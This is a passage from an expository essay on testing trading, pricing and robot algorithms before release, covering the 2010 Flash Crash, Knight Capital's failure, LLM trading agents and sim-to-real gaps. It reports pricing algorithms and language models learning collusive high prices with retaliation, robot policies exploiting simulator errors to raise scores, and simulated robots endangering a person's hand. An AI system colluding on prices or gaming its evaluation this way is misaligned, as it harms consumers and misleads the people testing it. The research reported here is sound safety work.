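In another paper with the short title *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini transaction during regular hours on the day of the crash and the three days before it. More than 15,000 accounts traded in that period. Using only the three earlier days, they identified accounts that bought and sold constantly but held little. They classified the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders made up about 34% of trading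 volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved. The High Frequency Traders' pattern showed no significant overall difference between the crash and the earlier days. The Market Makers' pattern did change. The falling phase lasted only about 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a modest change in the High Frequency Traders' behaviour, but it provides no evidence that they suddenly began trading in a new way.

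In ordinary trading, however, High Frequency Traders tended to take the last offers at a price just before it rose, which is closer to racing slower traders than to making a market for them. On the earlier days, they did about 34% of the buying that accepted someone else's standing offer. Their share was 58% among the last 100 contracts sold before the price moved up a step, and 15% just after the step.

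High Frequency Traders also had strict limits on their positions, and never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Together with the Market Makers, they never held more than 6,000, or 8% of Waddell & Reed's order.

The crash is a difficult case for simulated testing. A modeller who had copied the fast traders' behaviour from 3 to 5 May would have predicted their behaviour on 6 May roughly correctly. But the simulation would also have needed the right amount of selling. According to the regulators, long-term sellers' net sales in the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m. were about 15 times those in the same minutes of the previous three days. Data from those three days would have given the modeller no reason to test selling on that scale.

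### The dispute over the cause

The regulators put most weight on the large sale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 in that time, so the gap would have closed without it, assuming nobody else had acted differently.

CME Group objected that the sale was a genuine hedge and that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. The hedge was legitimate, but the loop shows why a day's volume is a poor measure of what a market can absorb. The order was larger than all the buy orders waiting at 2:30 combined.

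The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash, though. In the previous year the market had absorbed two one-day sales at least as large. One was by the same firm, which took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts on that occasion. Speed alone doesn't explain the crash either, because the program sold its last 40,000 contracts in the roughly six minutes after 2:45, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The sale probably did its damage only because there were too few other buyers, and once they came back the market could absorb it.

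In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from west London, with manipulating the E-mini market by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of his programs typically placed five large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they looked like heavy supply but rarely traded. He switched it on about 14 times on 6 May, and while it was running, its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the order book. He admitted to at least $12.9 million in unlawful gains over about five years.

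The agreement's account of Sarao's methods covers his trading that day but does not mention the crash. He had used the same program on the two previous days, and over the years he switched it on more than 3,600 times. Aldrich and colleagues analysed the full order book at one-millisecond intervals and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the market price as his and later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and argue that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They concede that if some trading programs were watching for such distant orders, his orders could have helped drive other traders away. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he got a year of home detention after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them catch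 others, so his sentence doesn't help show whether he caused the crash.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blame the crash on a break in the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others by buying from the seller and reselling elsewhere. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in the same market, as Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017). He and Yueshen found that prices for the same shares had drifted unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before they plunged. The E-mini later became more than 1% cheaper than SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close at once. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that selling in the cheaper market cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

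In the published version, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too fast, in which case the break in arbitrage was an early symptom of the crash. The break also fits with the regulators' account, since a fast sale does more harm when the seller is cut off from most buyers.

### Rebuilding the crash in a computer

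Nobody can rerun 6 May without the large sale, or without Sarao, to see what changes. Aldrich and colleagues add that researchers don't have the rules of the trading programs that were active that day. Several groups have therefore built artificial markets using *agent-based models*, which are simulations in which many individual traders follow rules and their combined trades set the price.

Roy Hayes, Mark Paddrik and colleagues published an artificial market for the E-mini in 2012 and applied it to the crash. They calibrated it by adjusting its settings to match data from the real market. Kirilenko and colleagues cite it as confirming their way of sorting traders into groups. An artificial market is useful for checking such a method because its builders know which group each trader belongs to. It is much weaker evidence about what the real traders would have done under different conditions.

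In Aldrich and colleagues' model, a large sale in a nervous market can produce a flash crash even without bad news. The chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower, long-term investors. The model suggests that Sarao's orders, which were far from the market price, should not have affected prices. They present the model as one possible explanation consistent with the data.

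Reproducing the crash is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, as the simplified loop shows. The real sale took about 20 minutes. The simulated sale also takes about 20 minutes if other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute and k is 9, or if they account for 30,000 a minute and k is 3. The market is close to the runaway point of 11 in the first case and far from it in the second, but the length of the sale doesn't distinguish between them. More data would rule out many such pairs, but a detailed model also has many more settings to adjust.

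Predicting the crash would have been even harder. At 2:30 p.m., a forecaster would have needed to know that a seller was about to start, what rule it would follow, and how many buyers would leave once prices fell. Aldrich and colleagues' ratio is also hard to use for prediction, because long-term investors can withdraw within minutes.

A simulation could still have been useful before the crash. A developer who ran the selling program at several values of k would have learned that its selling could accelerate out of control, though not whether or when it would, and could have set a minimum price. The developer would have had to suspect that rising volume might generate still more volume, and would probably have needed a simulator in which other traders responded to the program.

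### Pauses and price limits

In May 2010, while the SEC was still investigating the crash, its chairman testified that the agency was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. A *circuit breaker* stops trading when the price has moved too far too fast, and a *price band* blocks any trade outside a set range. Regulators can use either one without predicting or explaining traders' behavior.

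On 6 May, the exchange's circuit breaker paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to trigger when automatic sell orders were about to set each other off and push the price more than six index points, about half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning.

The E-mini began to recover almost immediately, and the regulators regard the pause as a success. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because traders may have returned once they could tell which prices were old. Published SPY trades had been arriving later and later, and shortly after the pause the delay reached 90 seconds and the data system began marking the trades as late. The regulators did not think data delays were a main cause of the crash. It is hard to separate the two explanations with only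 one pause and one recovery to study.

The private pauses that day had a different effect from an exchange-wide pause, which halts both buying and selling. When one firm's system stops, its offers disappear but other people's sell orders keep arriving. If many firms stop at once, nobody is left to buy.

In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes, and in September it extended them to more shares and some funds. Under that rule, trading in Accenture, which fell to one cent on 6 May, would have paused at about $36. The existing market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered that day.

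Ananth Madhavan concluded in 2012 that the reforms should reduce such disruptions but that a different trigger could still cause another crash (his study of the crash is summarised in CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*). Several more crashes followed, with different triggers. On 24 August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, even though the new rules were in force. In October 2016 sterling lost more than 6% in two minutes.

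In June 2017, a multimillion-dollar sale on the GDAX exchange pushed the price of the cryptocurrency ether from about $318 to $224. The drop triggered about 800 automatic sales, many by customers trading with borrowed money, and the price briefly fell to 10 cents. The E-mini's safeguard was built to interrupt a similar kind of chain reaction.

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London entered an order incorrectly, and Stockholm's main share index fell 6.8% in five minutes before rebounding. Nasdaq, which runs that exchange, refused to cancel the trades, so people who had sold at the low prices did not benefit from the rebound. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges had cancelled the worst trades, but a person who sold at 59% below the earlier price fell just short of the cut-off and got nothing back. Many traders told the regulators that the cut-off seemed arbitrary.

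Someone also has to choose the limits that trigger a pause. Tight limits can interrupt ordinary trading and may make traders hurry to sell when they see a pause coming, but if the limits are too loose, most of the damage happens before trading stops. An exchange can at least enforce the limits it chooses, because every order passes through its computers, but no single exchange handles all sterling trading.

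## Testing trading and pricing algorithms before release

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old code. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares at the time. The program it had just written was not at fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

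### Knight Capital's eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had updated its router so its customers could take part. The router split each customer order into smaller orders for various exchanges. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

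Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked. When orders arrived with the switch on, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which now kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

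Only 212 customer orders triggered the fault, but they produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

A more realistic simulation of Knight's new code would not have helped, because that code worked. The problem was that Knight was also running a different program on one of its eight servers. A crude test on the live servers would have been much more useful. If the router spread orders at random over the eight servers, 23 test orders with the switch on would have had a 95% chance of reaching the bad one, since (7/8)^23 is about 0.046. The test would have carried some risk, because the first order to reach that server would have started Power Peg in live trading, but stopping one runaway order would have been easier than stopping 212.

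Knight released the code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. This did not reveal the fault, presumably because no order used the switch until the exchange's programme opened. On the morning it opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before trading began, all containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the losses started, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly. This made things worse because those servers also still had Power Peg on them.

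Ten months earlier Knight had made the opposite mistake and let test data reach the market. After a weekend disaster drill, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### What the rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, sets out how investment firms must test trading algorithms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. Britain kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, focuses more on limiting what a broker's systems can do once they are connected to an exchange.

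| Requirement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests away from live markets (EU) | Mistakes in the new program's logic | Differences between the test machines and the live ones |
| Conformance tests (EU) | Garbled messages and misread market data | Valid orders that nobody intended |
| Controlled release, with limits on orders and positions (EU) | Faults that appear at small scale | Effects that appear only at full scale |
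| Kill switch (EU) | Further orders, once somebody notices | Trades that have already gone through |
| Preset limits on orders and capital (US) | Runaway orders, whatever caused them | Harm from orders that are all within the limits |

Conformance tests check that a firm's systems communicate properly with the exchange's, as the European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble. The exchanges accepted Knight's orders and executed millions of them, so the orders would presumably have passed such a test. A kill switch would have helped Knight more, but it cancels only orders that have not yet been executed, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

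The American rule would probably have prevented most of the loss if Knight had followed it. One internal account collected trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff had verified that its controls worked as intended, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

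The selling program in the May 2010 crash followed its instructions correctly, so neither set of rules would necessarily have stopped it. RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading, but that is hard to test without a market that responds to the algorithm.

### Replaying a market and simulating one

Trading firms usually rely on a *backtest*, which tests a trading or decision rule on recorded past data. The alternative is an agent-based model, in which simulated traders respond to the new program's actions. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) used both methods in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, to measure how far a single large order moves the price.

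In the replay, one program resubmitted real orders from a past morning while another added a single large order. In the first experiment, Balch and colleagues set this order at twice the number of shares available at the best price, and repeated the test 100 times for purchases and 100 times for sales. The price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path, because the first program kept submitting the recorded orders regardless of the added order.

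The interactive version used 100 very simple artificial traders, each of which decided at random whether to buy or sell and chose a price based on a noisy estimate of the share's value. Every simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference between the two runs came from that order. This time the price settled at a new level, partly because the traders now held different numbers of shares, which changed how much they would pay for the next one.

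A lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better, but it partly reflects the rules Balch and colleagues gave their traders. The researchers do not claim that either method is clearly better, and nobody can rerun a real market without the order to measure the order's effect.

The choice of method can determine whether a strategy makes money. Suppose a broker has promised a client 800 shares at $586.10 each and plans to buy them in two batches of 400, a few minutes apart. In a sample order book from Balch and colleagues' paper, sellers are offering 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. The highest offer to buy is $585.33.

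| Assumption in the test | Cost of 800 shares | Broker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Every share costs the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices | $468,508 | $372 profit |
| The first batch uses up offers, and identical ones replace them before the second | $468,768 | $112 profit |
| Nobody replaces the offers that the first batch used up | $468,982 | $102 loss |

The simplest backtests make the first assumption. A replay of recorded orders is closer to the second, because the price in the replay recovers between batches. If the price recovers only partly, the broker breaks even when the second batch incurs about half of the extra $214 in the last row. The result could also be worse than in the last row if sellers notice a large buyer and raise their prices.

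### Language models as traders

Backtesting a language model has an additional problem, because its training data may include what happened next. A model trained on text up to 2023 and asked to trade as if it were 2022 may use information about which companies later did well. *Profit Mirage* (2025) describes backtested profits that disappear once the test moves past the end of the model's training data. As a remedy, it proposes testing with counterfactual versions of the market information, which a model can't have memorised.

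Even without leakage, the early results were weak. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that several well-known trading agents had been tested on fewer than ten stocks for less than a year. Researchers had often chosen companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which people remember because their shares went up.

One of these agents, FinMem, had a reported return of 62% on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when holding the shares lost 20%. Li and colleagues reran it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and got returns of 20% and 5%. FinMem's largest fall from a peak was also bigger in the reruns, at 30% and 36% compared with the reported 11%. Earlier studies had left out details such as trading costs, so the reruns can't show how much of the gap came from any one cause.

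Li and colleagues then built a broader backtest called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. On randomly selected stocks, buying and holding returned an average of 6.7% a year, while FinMem lost a little money and another agent, FinAgent, returned 4.5%. On stocks chosen for their recent gains, FinAgent returned 14% a year, more than any other strategy tested on them, but its results varied so much that its lead could easily have been luck.

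Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on text from some of these years, but argue that this would have helped the agents, which still did worse than buying and holding. That is a good argument against these two agents on those models, but it can't defend a future agent that does well. Newer models may trade much better, but they were also trained on more recent text, so there are fewer past years outside their training data on which to test them.

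The obvious solution is to test on events that haven't happened yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 days, covering American shares and a prediction market. Models that scored high on a popular chatbot ranking did not necessarily trade well. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a similar live test that had been running for two months. It compared several agent designs, each with several underlying models, and found that the design affected results more than the model did. Testing only the language model may therefore miss much of what determines how the finished agent will trade.

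Live data prevents leakage, but it takes a long time to accumulate. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average yearly return above that of safe assets, divided by how much its returns vary. If the true ratio is S, the measured result after T years is typically about S × √T standard errors above zero. Statisticians usually look for about two standard errors. A strategy with a respectable ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years of data, and after 50 trading days its result is typically less than half a standard error above zero. The developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the test ends.

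Testing on a live feed also doesn't measure the agent's own price impact unless the agent places real orders. In paper trading, other traders set all the prices, as they do in a replay.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. This well-known simulation pointed to the problem before anyone had measured it in a real market.

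Each program used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a value Q(s, a) for charging price a in situation s, where the situation was the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × the highest value in the new situation]

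Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profits. The programs often chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

In the standard version, each item costs 1 to make. Two competing sellers who think only about the current round would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured what share of the extra monopoly profit the programs obtained, so 0% means full competition and 100% means full monopoly. The share was typically 70 to 90% across a wide range of settings.

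High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price after the learning had finished. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels keep their members from cheating.

A seller who backtested such a program on a competitor's past prices would probably not have discovered this. The recorded competitor never retaliates against price cuts, so the program has nothing to gain by keeping its price high.

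Critics mainly objected that the learning took too long, often hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and even at one a minute they would take about a year, during which demand and costs would have to stay roughly constant. A seller could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. But when Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), tested programs against partners they had not trained with, the collusion broke down because the programs had overfitted to their original partners. Collusion became more robust when the researchers restricted the strategies available to the programs. So the sim-to-real gap can also mean that a harm seen in simulation does not appear in the market.

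Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that something similar happens in practice. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), studied the period around 2017, when automated pricing software became widely available there. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. Margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but not at stations without a nearby competitor. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by about 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear.

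This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasts of demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on local conditions. Their data also can't show whether the software learned to retaliate as Calvano's programs did. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that software can raise prices without collusion, because a competitor who expects an immediate response has little reason to cut prices. The simulation correctly predicted that pricing software could weaken competition, but learned retaliation may not be the cause.

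Language models weaken the objection about learning times. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues put language models in a market similar to Calvano's and found that they reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. A company that rewrites a sentence of the instructions after testing may therefore need to test again.

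Winston Dou and colleagues reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that simulated trading programs learned to avoid aggressive trading and share larger profits. In some markets the programs punished aggressive trading, and in others a shared learning bias steered them away from it. A regulator looking for an agreement between firms would find none in either case.

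### Supervised live testing in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tried to bring testing closer to actual use. Since 2016 it has run a regulatory sandbox where firms test new financial products, often with a limited number of real customers. In 2025 it added AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use an AI system in real conditions. Ed Towers, who heads one of the FCA's data science units, presents the scheme as a way to overcome "POC paralysis", in which firms keep running proofs of concept and never release anything. His article invited applications for the second group of firms (Towers, 2026).

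The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second started in April 2026 with eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS (FCA, 2026). They are testing uses such as supporting consumers with investments, making payments through AI agents and detecting money laundering. Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, provides technical help.

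The FCA's live trials should catch some problems that a simulation would miss, such as customers misunderstanding advice or a bank's old software sending the wrong data. Knight's mismatch between servers is the kind of fault that appears only on live systems. But firms apply to take part and the FCA selects them, so the participants are probably more careful than average. The trials also include too few firms at a time to show what would happen if most banks' agents moved their customers' savings on the same day.

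The clearest result so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice published in October. It draws on the live tests, a separate sandbox for earlier experiments and ordinary supervision. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), and explains how existing rules apply to AI without adding new ones. Demand for the FCA's older services is also growing, with AI featuring in 37% of applications to its sandbox and a related advice service, up from 31% in 2025, according to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026).

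None of this yet shows whether live testing prevents harm. The second group was due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (*AI Live Testing*, 2025).

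## Robots trained and tested in simulation

Roboticists can measure the sim-to-real gap more directly than most other developers because they can run the same program in a simulator and in the real world, and can reset the real setup between tests, which is impossible with a stock market. A robot's *policy* is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. A laboratory can have one policy pick up a can a hundred times in a simulator and a hundred times on a real table, then put everything back and repeat the test with another policy.

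In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit simulation with four-legged robots that walk over rough ground and drones that beat human champions in races. But they rank the gap between simulation and reality among the field's most pressing problems, and they think it is unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool.

### One push, repeated 2,000 times

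Even a simple push is hard to simulate. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (Yu, Bauza and colleagues, 2016), an industrial robot pushed a square steel block 15 centimetres in a straight line, repeating the same push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. The robot's position was accurate to 0.1 mm, and cameras tracked the block to within 0.5 mm. On ABS, a hard plastic, the block's final positions had a standard deviation of 5.5 mm and fell into at least three clusters. On rubbery polyurethane, the standard deviation was 11.7 mm.

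The simulator used for comparison gave a single answer, which was about 3 cm from the average result on ABS. That gap is more than five times the standard deviation, so random variation does not explain it. On plywood the same answer was only about 6 mm from the average, so anyone who had validated the simulator on plywood alone would have thought it quite accurate.

Friction varied across a single sheet of material, and the block polished the surface as it slid. After 100 passes, friction on Delrin, another hard plastic, had fallen by 22%. On polyurethane, friction rose steeply with speed, although under the standard friction law, friction does not depend on speed.

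A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017), repeated many different pushes 100 times each. Some pushes left the block in nearly the same place every time, while others left it in widely varying places. A statistical model trained on recorded pushes predicted both the average result and the spread. It needed only about 100 examples to predict the average better than a standard physics formula. The range of outcomes was easier to predict than any single outcome, as with the chaotic sequences described earlier.

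### Where the gap comes from

Most simulators save computing time by treating objects as perfectly rigid and contact as something that happens at a few points. Real objects bend, stick and slip, which matters a great deal for a robot hand. Simulators also often add simple random noise to a depth camera's measurements, but real depth cameras lose whole patches at the edges of objects and on shiny surfaces. Simulated motors usually deliver the requested force at once, while real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery drains.

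These errors build up as the robot works. If the gripper closes slightly late and nudges the can, the next camera image shows a scene that would not have occurred in the simulator, and the robot's next movement may be worse.

*Physical AI* (2026) adds two problems that are easier to miss. The robot may meet objects and tasks its training did not cover, or the simulator may count as a success something that would fail in reality. For example, the simulator may record a part as correctly inserted because the part reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

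Training can make a simulator's errors worse by rewarding policies that exploit them. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate indoors. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, so policies trained there learned to take shortcuts by running into walls. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. A trained policy can therefore come to rely routinely on a simulator error that would affect an ordinary program only occasionally, and its simulated score will rise as a result.

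### Narrowing the gap

*System identification* means adjusting a simulator's settings until the simulated robot moves like the real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used it to build SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing robot arms:

1. They took existing recordings of a real arm's movements and the commands that produced them.
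2. They sent the same commands to the simulated arm.
3. They measured how far the two arms' paths differed in position and angle.
4. They searched for the joint stiffness and damping that made this difference smallest, then repeated the search over a narrower range, for three rounds in all.

Before the adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a drink can that the real one had picked up, and afterwards it grasped the can. This method corrects wrong values in the simulator, but it can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

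*Domain randomisation* does not require the developer to know the right values. The developer draws the friction, weights, lighting and delays at random for each training run, so the policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If the real values fall inside that range, the policy should work there too. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an automated version that starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds. But randomisation only varies what is already in the simulator, so a policy trained with every level of friction may still never have handled a soft object.

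Randomising the simulated scenes also seems more useful for training than for testing. When Li and colleagues averaged SIMPLER's test results over many randomised scenes, the correlation with real success was 0.78. When they instead matched the scene to photographs of the real laboratory, it was 0.92.

A third remedy is to add a *residual model*, a learned correction for the simulator's errors. The developer runs the same commands on the robot and in the simulator, records the differences, and trains a neural network to predict them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the simulated block moved 98 mm along one axis, while the real block moved an average of 68 mm on ABS. A network trained on such pushes would learn to subtract about 30 mm. Researchers have also used residual models for fast drones, with a network adding the air forces that the aerodynamic model leaves out. The network can learn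 only from recorded situations, so its corrections may be poor in others.

None of these methods has to make the simulator perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a policy does in them. A policy that grips firmly enough may succeed at any plausible level of friction, in which case an error in the simulated friction hardly affects its performance.

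### Judging a simulator as a test

A developer choosing between policies mainly needs to know whether the ones that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. Kadian and colleagues tested this with nine navigation policies, making 810 runs split equally between a real room with cardboard obstacles and a simulated copy made from a scan of it. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely.

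The correlation rose to 0.84 when they turned off the sliding and left out artificial noise in the robot's movements. They also ranked the policies by a score that rewards short routes, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order with the original settings and 5 with the new ones. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Still, matching the simulator to the real set-up made a large difference in other work too. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general set of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.48 with real performance, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. Scores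 in a simulation built to resemble the real experiments had a correlation of 0.90 with real performance.

Correlation alone doesn't measure how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are, so SIMPLER's developers introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these values over all the policies. A perfect score is 0.

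Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on the real robot. If one simulator reverses the order of the first two, the policies' values are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the average is 0.03. If another simulator reverses the order of the last two, the values are 0, 0.45 and 0.45, and the average is 0.30. Each simulator misranks one pair, but the second could lead a developer to choose a much worse policy.

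SIMPLER scored 0.056 on this measure across six policies. In its simulations, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot arm, while RT-1-X was less so. The researchers checked this prediction by wrapping the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and found the same difference.

SIMPLER has been less reliable for later policies. *AutoEval* (2025) found one that usually managed to put an eggplant in a sink on the real robot but did very badly at the same task in SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five newer policies, nine tasks and 1,115 real runs. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The robot and tasks differed from those in the original SIMPLER study, so the newer policies may not be the only reason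 for SIMPLER's lower correlation. Either way, a developer can't assume that a simulator validated on older policies will be accurate for a new one.

In the same comparison, unfamiliar objects caused the most policy failures on the real robot, followed by rearranged layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena rearranged layouts caused by far the most failures. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore have concentrated on layouts, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on the real robot.

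A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be wrong about how often they fail. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in reality, and 99%, 98% and 97% of the time in simulation. The correlation is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet every policy fails ten times as often as the simulator predicts. SIMPLER's developers acknowledged this and aimed only to predict which policies would do better than others. That is enough for choosing what to work on next, but deciding whether a robot is safe to release depends on the failure rate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise lists ranking, success prediction and risk profile as separate properties for a simulator to preserve, though its main measure is a correlation.

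### Video models as simulators

Building a simulated kitchen by hand can take months. Since 2025 many researchers have instead used video models, which learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement. The robot's control policy uses the predicted images to choose the next movement, and the model then predicts what the cameras will see after that movement.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its Veo 2 video model to test robot policies in simulation. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials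 and found that it ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most, followed by a new background and then extra toys on the table. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could plausibly arise by chance.

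The most useful safety application may be searching for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team staged both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This kind of search doesn't require an accurate failure rate, because testers can check each discovery on the real robot. But finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because the model still makes errors with contact and small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

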